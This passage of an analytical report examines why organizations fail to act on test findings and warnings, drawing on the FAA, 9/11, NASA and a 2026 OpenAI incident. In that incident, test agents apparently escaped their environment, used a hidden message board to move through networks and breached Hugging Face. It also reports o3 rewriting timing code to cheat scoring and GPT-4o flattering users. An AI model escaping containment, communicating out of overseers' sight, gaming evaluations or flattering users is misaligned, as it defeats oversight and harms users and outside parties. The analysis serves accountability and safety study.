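By late May, one team at OpenAI knew that the company's models were getting out. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes this knowledge to OpenAI as a whole, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained whom it told. The finding seems to have got lost between groups, as the red team's findings did at the FAA. OpenAI also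 acknowledged that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, which would make it easier for each group to leave it to another.

The decision of 27 June looks most like normalization. The responders traced an alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move around the network, and let the test continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The responders may have been used to such behavior, since AI researchers have known for years that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI says that all the leading models do it. Zvi remarks in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI did not seem especially surprised, in another report, that a model had escaped from its test environment.

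A more ordinary explanation is that the responders were looking at a hacking test. Agents in such a test are supposed to attack things, so tracing the alert to the test could easily have seemed to resolve it. If so, they misjudged where the test ended, which could happen without anyone's standards slipping over time.

Vaughan's process also requires repetition, with each acceptance making the next one easier. In the O-ring case, largely the same group of people reviewed the damage for more than four years. OpenAI's record covers less than three months and contains only one explicit decision to tolerate what the agents were doing. Eight days after that decision, responders treated the next sign as a serious incident and took the store offline. Normalization may have contributed to the June decision, but the evidence doesn't establish it. If the responders' notes showed that they cited earlier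 episodes as a reason to carry on, that would be good evidence of normalization. Notes showing that they had never heard of the May activity would be evidence against it.

The restart on 7 July more closely resembles NASA's practice of fixing the latest problem and flying again. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had solved the problem. The company had repaired a particular weakness and erased the message board by rebuilding the store. But the agents still tended to look for ways around obstacles. Zvi argues more generally that a model that has found several surprising ways out of its environment will probably find more after engineers close the known ones.

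OpenAI describes no retest before the restart. Its timeline does include three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store, all of which failed. Three failures are very weak evidence that a barrier works. By the same calculation as for the shuttle, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Even that calculation assumes that later attempts would resemble the first three. The agents kept looking for other methods, and less than two days later one of those methods worked.

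Tolerating a weakness was more dangerous with the agents than with O-rings, because later models could get better at exploiting it, whereas damage on one shuttle flight did not make the next flight's rings more likely to fail. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read messages earlier models had left. Some training runs also rewarded models for getting results by exploiting their surroundings, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one run. A month without incident with one model was therefore poor evidence about its successor, because the successor had practised on the same weakness.

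There is some evidence that OpenAI gambled knowingly, an explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had e-mailed executives months earlier about inadequate monitoring during tests. If the report is accurate, the lack of monitoring was partly a choice.

Outsiders have not been able to check most of this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The company's response was outside their scope. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what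 they could see. METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did in July, but we depend almost entirely on OpenAI to explain why people there did not act in May and June.

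## Who pays for the fix and who benefits

An organization can fully accept a test finding and still decide that fixing the weakness isn't worth its money, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Its managers don't have to call the test unrealistic or come to see the risk as normal.

### The cost rule

A manager who cares only about the organization's own finances will repair a flaw if

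s × p × L > C

where L is the total loss from an attack or accident, p is how much the repair lowers its yearly probability, s is the share of the loss that falls on the organization, and C is the yearly cost of the repair.

Suppose a repair costs $2 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million loss. Society saves $10 million a year in expectation, five times the cost:

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

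If a repair costs $2 million and prevents a $10 million loss, an organization that bears 10% of the loss saves only $1 million, so it declines the repair. It would need to bear more than 20% before the repair paid for itself.

Whether this counts as discounting depends on whose losses we include. The manager gave the finding its full weight when deciding about the company's money, and the shareholders might have no complaint. But other people would bear the remaining 90% of the loss, and the manager left their losses out of the decision.

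Many repairs cost money once and work for years. If the $2 million were a single payment for a repair that lasted five years, the organization would save about $5 million and should go ahead even with its 10% share. A manager who expects to change jobs after a year would still see a $2 million cost and a $1 million saving.

Real managers are less selfish than this rule assumes, and some worry a great deal about hurting people. If customers leave after a disaster, the organization's share of the loss can also rise well above anything a court would order. The rule is most useful for predicting that repairs will be hardest to get where the harm would fall on outsiders.

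### Why prevention earns little credit

A manager who skips the repair in the example has a 94% chance of getting through three years without the loss:

0.98³ ≈ 0.94

A manager who pays for the repair also gets through three years without the loss, but has spent $6 million. Superiors who judge by results will usually see the same outcome from both managers and prefer the one who spent less.

The best-known study of this problem, Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they carried out more than a dozen case studies of improvement programs in industries including cars, semiconductors and oil. They drew on interviews, observation and company records, and built simulation models of what they found.

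In a "capability trap", managers respond to a shortfall in output by pressing their staff to work harder, and the staff find some of the extra hours by cutting maintenance and training. Output rises at first because neglected equipment takes time to wear out. By the time it fails, the staff are further behind and have even less time for repairs.

The early success also misleads managers. Suppose a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each employee. Employees find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours but not the skipped work, and concludes that pressure worked three times as well as it did.

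Promotions make the trap harder to escape. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company rewarded its heroes, and credited their career to rescuing troubled projects. People promoted for such rescues tend to favour others like themselves. At another firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped that a colleague's would be discovered first.

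Security repairs compete for the same working hours, so the trap plausibly applies to them too. Repenning and Sterman saw it in almost every organization they studied, but a dozen or so case studies can't establish how common it is elsewhere. Their cases also came from production and product development, where neglect eventually shows up as lower output. A neglected security flaw may have no visible effect until someone exploits it, which probably strengthens the incentive to neglect repairs.

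In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how much voters reward spending on disaster prevention. They compared US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election, the damage from disasters, and the vote for the president's party. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for the national result each year. In effect, they tested whether a county that received more money than usual then voted more for the president's party than usual.

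Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

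The standard error of the $7 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects. If the government had already chosen the best ones, the next dollar would prevent less damage.

Healy and Malhotra also found that only direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won none that they could detect. Voters may therefore prefer a cheque to a public service, whether the service comes before or after a disaster. This complicates the usual reading of the study, that voters ignore prevention because they can't see a disaster that didn't happen. Under either explanation, an official who prevents a disaster goes unrewarded, but it is less certain that a company's directors would judge a manager as these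 voters judged presidents.

### Airport screening before September 2001

Airlines had to pay for passenger screening in the United States before the September 11 attacks. FAA regulations made them responsible for the checkpoints, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004).

GAO described the results to Congress ten days after the attacks. Screeners generally earned the minimum wage or slightly more. At one airport they started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same airport paid $7. Turnover averaged 126% a year at the 19 largest airports and reached 416% at one of them. Screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects in FAA tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and they got worse in the 1990s. They did worse when the tests were more realistic, and the FAA's own red team was finding the same thing.

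The cost rule gives a rough idea of why airlines didn't spend more. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) estimates that they spent $448 million on screening in 2000. RAND's *Compensating the Victims of 9/11* counted $38.1 billion in payouts to people and businesses after the attacks, of which $19.6 billion came from insurers and $15.8 billion from government programs. Suppose the airlines had doubled their spending on screening. For society as a whole, the extra money would have been worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1.2 percentage points:

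$448 million / $38.1 billion ≈ 0.012

If the airlines expected to bear 10% of the loss, the fix would have had to cut the chance of that loss by about 12 percentage points to justify its cost to them. This calculation relies on hindsight, since hardly anyone was planning for a loss that large, and the payouts exclude uncompensated harm.

A single airline had even less reason to pay for better screening. GAO noted that weapons sometimes got through one checkpoint and were caught only at screening for a later flight. An airline that spent more would therefore have protected its competitors' flights too, while those competitors kept their own costs low.

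*Adaptation*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's report, includes testimony that the airlines resisted spending on security. The Department of Transportation's inspector general described "great pressures from the air carriers to control security costs". A longtime FAA security official called the airlines' approach to security rules "decry, deny and delay", and said that they had recognized their own interest in safety but not in security. That contrast fits the cost rule. An airline that neglects maintenance can expect to lose its own aircraft and take the blame, whereas one with weak screening can hope that terrorists will choose another airline's flight.

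A simpler explanation is that airlines thought the risk was low. No hijacking had occurred in the United States for a decade, and the FAA itself thought the danger was under control. If airlines agreed, they would have estimated p to be so low that more screening looked like a waste even to a company that would bear the entire loss. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both probably contributed. Stricter screening would also have inconvenienced passengers. In 1993, officials rejected a complete ban on knives partly because the extra false alarms would have lengthened the queues at checkpoints.

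After the attacks, the U.S. Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act*, which limited each airline's liability for the attacks to the amount of its insurance and gave the industry $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. According to Clifford Law Offices' *Second Circuit Affirms $1.2 Billion 9/11 Property Damage Settlement*, airlines and security companies later settled most of the property claims for $1.2 billion, about 3% of the payouts RAND counted. The law can't explain airlines' earlier decisions unless they had expected a rescue. But an industry rescued once may reasonably expect another rescue, which lowers the share of the next loss it plans for.

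GAO found that 100 of 102 other countries with international airports made airports or the government responsible for screening, rather than airlines. In a joint test with the FAA, one foreign country's screeners detected more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. GAO did not name the country, which weakens the evidence against airline screening, because it may have been Canada, one of the five countries GAO visited, where airlines also did the screening. Removing the airlines' incentive to save money was also not enough to get vulnerabilities fixed promptly, since some stayed open for a long time under the TSA.

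### When a written finding is a legal risk

A company that knew about a danger and did nothing is usually in a worse legal position than one that didn't know, and a test report is good evidence that it knew. Managers may therefore repair a flaw that testing reveals, or avoid testing in the first place.

Suppose the company again faces a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million loss. It would bear 10% of the loss if it had never tested for the flaw, but 30% if a court saw a written finding the company had ignored. In this example, a test is free and certain to find the flaw.

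| Company's choice | Share of the loss | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | $1 million |
| Test, but no repair | 30% | $3 million |
| Test and repair | None, because the repair removes the risk | $2 million |

Once the report exists, the company saves money by making the repair, but never running the test is cheaper still. If courts also held the company 30% liable for flaws it should have known about, skipping the test would cost $3 million, and testing and repairing would become the cheapest choice. Liability limited to flaws the company has documented therefore discourages testing, and extending it to flaws a careful company would have found reverses that incentive.

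A company can also run a test and avoid writing down the result. Some evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits discourages record-keeping. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated General Motors' defective ignition switches for the company's board in 2014, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. But this is only one company, and the missing records were meeting notes, not test reports. The engineers in the "liars' club" also hid defects, but they did so out of fear of their managers, so their case isn't evidence about the effect of the law. Companies have a clear incentive in theory not to test, but these cases don't show how often one has cancelled a test for that reason.

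Governments can reduce the legal risk of knowing about a weakness by compensating victims without regard to fault. The fund that U.S. Congress created for victims of the September 11 attacks paid claims without considering negligence, and applicants gave up most rights to sue. What an airline had known about its checkpoints therefore did not affect those claims. A company that expected this arrangement would have less reason to avoid written findings, but also less reason to act on them.

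### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts about a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, against evidence that users liked it. The company describes the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, one of which used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them, even when this is bad for them.

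Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company did not specifically test for it before release.

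OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, rolling it out over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began withdrawing the update, a process that took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about users' mental health.

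Willison, in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers had reported a feeling rather than a specific weakness. Judged as a complete finding, their report was too vague for managers to know what they were risking.

The evidence on the other side was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a measure of approval, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. The automated tests didn't depend on approval, but none measured sycophancy. The managers therefore had good reason to give the experts' doubts more weight.

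OpenAI does not say that money or a deadline influenced the decision, so this is only a possible example of the cost rule. But OpenAI was much less likely to get credit for holding the update back than for releasing it. If it had held the update back, it would have lost a version that users liked, and no one would have known what the testers had prevented. OpenAI could also withdraw the update in a day, which kept the risk to the company low, although users bore part of the harm in the meantime.

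OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was expert judgment and the measurements looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release and might let volunteers try some models early.

### Shorter testing before release

Safety testing delays a developer's sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers of newer models sometimes got less than a week. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI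 push* said the company should have been getting more cautious as its models improved.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes the testers' other complaints. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only for older and less capable models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

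OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The reply about automation is partly convincing. A set of questions that once took people weeks can take a computer a day, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Some testers also had more than a few days. METR spent three weeks on o3, one of the models in question, before its release. METR found that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in about 1% to 2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case,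 o3 rewrote the timing code so that a slow program would appear fast.

But automation mostly speeds up tests people have already thought of. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, and the only warning came from people who had spent time using the model. A shorter schedule leaves less time for such hands-on testing, so testers have less chance to turn a vague doubt into a specific finding that would be harder for managers to dismiss.

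Charnock and colleagues found that many outside testers still had little time in 2026, though their study doesn't show whether the typical test had become shorter since 2025. Competition gives developers a reason to keep tests short. A company that delays a release alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if all of them waited the same two weeks, none would lose much. Some safety frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

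## Discrediting the person who reports

Testers can also lose a manager's goodwill or even their job for reporting a weakness. Experiments have found that people hold back bad news, that listeners dislike whoever brings it, and that decision-makers ignore warnings from people they think have no standing to give them. When testers hold back, the finding is weakened before it reaches anyone with authority. People in authority are also less likely to believe a finding if they dislike the tester or think the tester has no standing to report it.

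### Experiments on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". In their experiment, students had to tell another participant to phone home. Some knew that the news waiting for him was good, and others knew it was bad. The students who knew it was bad were less likely to tell him what kind of news to expect, even though nobody could have blamed them for it.

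Even people whose job includes giving bad news soften it. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* reports that doctors often play down a diagnosis for fear that the patient will lose hope. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) argues that the same reluctance makes failing software projects worse. A red team is probably less prone to it, because its members look good when they find something. The manager who summarizes their report for an executive has no such incentive, and so is more likely to soften a finding.

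*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge someone who merely delivers bad news. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes the main one. Participants could win an extra $2, depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a second, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the second assistant as less likeable than winners did.

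In another experiment, people could win 50 cents by guessing whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. In one experiment, people also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent, which undermines a finding more directly than dislike does. People disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected, and less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

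Red teams are in a worse position than these messengers because testers do hope their attacks will succeed. The experiments give reason to expect that listeners will also reject accurate news, but they don't show how often this happens, because they measured what people thought of the messenger.

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term "deaf effect" after interviewing auditors whose warnings about troubled software projects had been ignored, and had in some cases got them fired. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) tested the effect in a role-playing experiment. Participants considered a warning more relevant if the person giving it was credible, and the person's gender also made a difference. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a follow-up with 105 students, in which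 it also mattered whether reporting problems was part of the person's job.

*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* describes a later experiment. Belgian students played an insurance executive whose pensions project would earn €60 million if it launched first and worked reliably, and nothing otherwise. An internal auditor had found serious weaknesses in the project's testing and advised changing course. Some students, chosen at random, read that project teams treated the auditor as a trusted partner. The rest read that he had a long history of exposing failings and embarrassing project owners, and was not to be trusted.

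The researchers analysed 103 of 171 students, after dropping unusable answers and students who misremembered the auditor's message. Students with the trusted auditor were much less willing to continue the project. The standardized effect was 0.44, which is a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations if the two groups were about the same size. The researchers also tried having the auditor add that most of the executive's peers would change course. This helped only when the auditor was a trusted partner, and even the overall benefit barely met a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

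*Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) had already reported the same advantage for trusted auditors in two experiments, so the basic result is fairly solid, at least for imaginary projects. It is less clear that the students were wrong to ignore the hostile auditor. They had read that he was not to be trusted, so it was reasonable to give him less weight. But they had also read that he often exposed failings, which was some reason to think he had found another.

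### Dzakovic after his disclosure

Bogdan Dzakovic, the FAA red team member, had tried the normal channels first. In a statement at *The Paul Revere Forum*, an event for national security whistleblowers, he said he sent a memo up the chain of command to the head of the FAA in 1998 and never got a reply. His lawyers had warned him that it would be reckless to expect the law to protect him if he spoke out. An agency could also revoke his security clearance, which he said would make him ineligible for protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

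When the TSA absorbed the FAA's security division, it gave Dzakovic what TSA head Admiral Loy called "various duties" helping the new airport security directors. Dzakovic told the Office of Special Counsel that he had not had meaningful work since making his disclosures. In late January 2003, at about the time the office asked the government about this, the TSA moved him to another job. Loy said the new job would use Dzakovic's skill at assessing threats, but Dzakovic called it "make-work" and said both jobs were retaliation.

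The TSA's ban on using former red team members in covert testing also applied to Dzakovic. Loy presented it as a safeguard against "continued questionable performance" by the old team, which in effect blamed the testers for what their managers had failed to do. The ban is weaker evidence of retaliation against Dzakovic personally, because it also covered colleagues who had made no disclosure.

Elaine Kaplan, the special counsel, accepted that the TSA might have good reasons for a fresh start, but her office found it unclear why Dzakovic, a valued senior tester, had no part in the new program. She publicly thanked him for his courage. When she closed the file on his disclosures in March 2003, his separate complaint of retaliation was still open, and she promised to investigate it vigorously. We do not know how that complaint ended, so the retaliation remains an allegation. Whatever the TSA's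 motive, Dzakovic was no longer working as a tester, and he was one of the few people who knew how the old tests had worked.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones was an engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on its AI image generator but tested it in his own time. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the product. Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete the letter, and he did.

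Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft replied that they had looked into his technique and that it did not get past their safety filters. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about a broader problem. He said that the image generator produced violent and sexualized pictures in response to harmless prompts, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it or to stop describing it as suitable for all ages. Microsoft answered that it had proper internal channels for such concerns. Within days of CNBC's report on his letter, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, though others still produced disturbing images.

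Jones was probably at a disadvantage because image safety was not his job. Microsoft does not seem to have attacked his character. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) found that people ignore bad news from someone whose role does not include reporting it.

The quick repair suggests that part of what he reported was correct and easy to fix. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft had previously disbelieved him, because the publicity also gave the company more reason to act. His original claim about DALL-E 3 is still in dispute. A company can also have a good reason to keep a flaw private, but only while it is working to fix it.

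### Warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives about poor monitoring. They had a better claim to be heard than Jones did, since they were warning their own company about its own tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. In the passage that Marcus quotes, the employees say the company then added no security measures.

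Reporters saw the e-mails, so the warnings are well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name. "Ignored" is a little strong, because the executives did answer. They reportedly cited the release schedule, which has nothing to do with who the employees were. On this evidence, the case illustrates cost and deadlines better than discrediting.

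People outside the company described something closer to discrediting. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports that several independent researchers had recently found flaws that exposed OpenAI staff's internal messages, source code, and users' ChatGPT conversations. The researchers said that OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. An unrelated paper, *Shooting the messenger* (2013), found that people reject outsiders' criticism of their group regardless of the quality of the argument.

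OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for concerns, and acts promptly when independent researchers report a flaw. He acknowledged it needs to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI research and development. His account of how OpenAI treats outside reports contradicts the researchers'. The dates when each report arrived and each repair was finished would show which account is right.

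Two critics spoke to the Times under their own names. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longstanding critic, blamed both weak security and careless training, and added that other AI companies were not much better. Their opinions are informed, but neither man vouched for the e-mails or the researchers' reports.

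*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, November 2026) traced such warnings to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. It relied on five people familiar with the matter. Some of them may also have spoken to the Times, so the two stories may not be independent evidence of a pattern.

### When the reporter's record is fair evidence

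Managers are entitled to consider who is warning them. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A careful tester reports a flaw in 80% of flawed systems and 5% of sound ones. A careless tester also reports one in 80% of flawed systems, but in 40% of sound ones too. After a warning, the chance of a real flaw depends heavily on which tester gave it:

Careful tester: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

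Careless tester: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.18

A manager would be wrong to give both warnings the same weight, but also wrong to ignore the careless tester's, since a flaw is nearly twice as likely once that tester has reported one. The tester's record matters only until someone else checks the claim. If a colleague repeats the attack and it works, it no longer matters whether the first tester was careless or wanted revenge on the boss.

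The same applies to motives. Someone with a grudge can easily exaggerate what managers intended, but will have more trouble exaggerating a test result that other people can look up. Dzakovic's allegations roughly fit this pattern. The records confirmed the high failure rates he described, but investigators could not confirm that managers had deliberately hidden them. His mistake about Frankfurt was a good reason to check his other claims, but it did not justify doubting that screeners had missed all 31 bombs.

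When an organization doubts a reporter, it can ask what it would have done if its most trusted tester had reported the same thing. If it would have repeated the attack, it should do so now. A company with thousands of reports can reasonably use reporters' track records to decide which to check first, as long as it checks the rest later. Scrutiny of the reporter becomes discrediting when it replaces checking the report, or when the reporter loses a job or access before anyone has checked it.

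The inspector general's handling of Dzakovic mostly passes this test, because his staff checked most of the claims against the team's records. They did less well on retesting, where they relied partly on the two managers Dzakovic had accused. Those managers had at least as much reason to slant their accounts as he did, and fair scrutiny must also cover the motives of people with reassuring news. The TSA's ban on the former testers fails the test, because it came without any finding against them.

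Microsoft and OpenAI partly passed this test with Jones if they examined his technique, as they said they did. Telling him to delete his letter did not address whether the technique worked.

### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

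If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. That last duty may help findings the most, because a report reaches the company's leaders even if a manager would rather not hear it.

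The law's main limit is that the danger must be catastrophic, meaning it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Jones's complaint about violent images would have fallen far short of that threshold, and he did not have a safety job. The OpenAI employees might qualify, depending on their roles and on whether poorly monitored tests posed that serious a danger. Freelance testers are not employees, so SB 53 does not protect them. California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees, but mainly when they report something they believe is illegal, and weak monitoring may not be illegal.

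Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but the directive's preamble states that their motives should be irrelevant to whether they get protection.

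The European rules also have gaps. They protect reports of breaches of EU law, but a model can have a dangerous weakness even if its developer has broken no rule. Someone who goes to the press is generally protected only if official reports have led to no action, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would be risky or pointless. An employee in San Francisco may also find it hard to invoke European law against an American employer.

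Both laws cover how the reporter is treated, so an employer can obey them without fixing the flaw. They do little for independent researchers, who have no job at the company to lose. Neither law was written to stop a company from closing a researcher's account or threatening to sue.

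## Why public agencies fail to change, from the CIA to AI regulators

Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 let AI staff take a warning to a public agency, but the agency may not act on it. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart examines her main example of an adaptation failure, which is that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) fixed so few of their known weaknesses before the September 11 attacks.

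Zegart argues that new programs are weak evidence that an agency has adapted, because it also has to change as fast as the threats it faces. Direct US spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled in the 1990s, the CIA set up a unit to track Osama bin Laden in 1996, and the FBI made terrorism a top priority in 1998. But on September 11, 2001, only 6% of the FBI's staff were working on counterterrorism, and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had only five analysts working full-time on al-Qaeda.

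### Counting the recommendations

To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, Zegart looked for weaknesses that people had pointed out before the attacks. She collected every major unclassified study of US intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, twelve in all. Six came from bipartisan commissions, three from think tanks and three from inside the government, including the FBI's own strategic plan. Together they made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. Zegart then traced what had happened to those 340 by the day of the attacks:

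| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even the count of 35 successes may be too high. The book says that several of them only called for more study of a problem, and Zegart's blog post *9/11: Hindsight Bias?* (2007) says that most of them did.

Five of the studies, with 59 of the 340 recommendations, date from 1999 or later, which left the agencies little time to act on them. Excluding these recommendations doesn't change the result much. Even if all 59 led to no action, the agencies took no action on 209 of the other 281, or 74%.

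The count has other limits. Zegart counted recommendations study by study, so an idea that appeared in several studies is counted several times. For example, six of the twelve studies recommended that intelligence officers spend time working in other agencies. Deciding what counts as one recommendation also takes judgment. The book credits a House committee's study with 82 recommendations in one place and 75 in another. Zegart also deliberately did not rate the proposals, and she thinks some now look shortsighted. The table is good evidence that most proposals were not acted on, but it does not show that agencies made 268 separate mistakes.

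Zegart argues that the proposals nevertheless addressed the right problems. Of the 340, 84% dealt with personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, or recruiting spies. Official investigations after the attacks found serious failings in the same areas. But these categories are broad enough to cover most of what can go wrong in an intelligence agency, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

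The rate of action looks very low compared with the 86% of GAO's recommendations that the Department of Homeland Security acted on. One likely reason is that a commission, unlike GAO, usually disbands after it reports, so it can't follow up.

### Three causes

Zegart's explanation has three parts: the nature of organizations, the self-interest of officials, and the fragmented structure of the US government.

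Dividing up work lets people specialize, but it makes it harder for one part of an organization to know what another has learned. The FBI had 56 field offices that worked largely on their own, which suited the investigation of local crime. In the summer of 2001, agents in three of these offices came across pieces of the September 11 plot without knowing about each other's cases. An agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis detained a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui. The New York office began looking for two of the future hijackers.

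Habits also become harder to change as an organization ages, and public agencies can keep bad ones longer than companies can. A badly run company may go bankrupt, but one study Zegart cites found that, in a sample of US government agencies from 1923, 85% still existed fifty years later.

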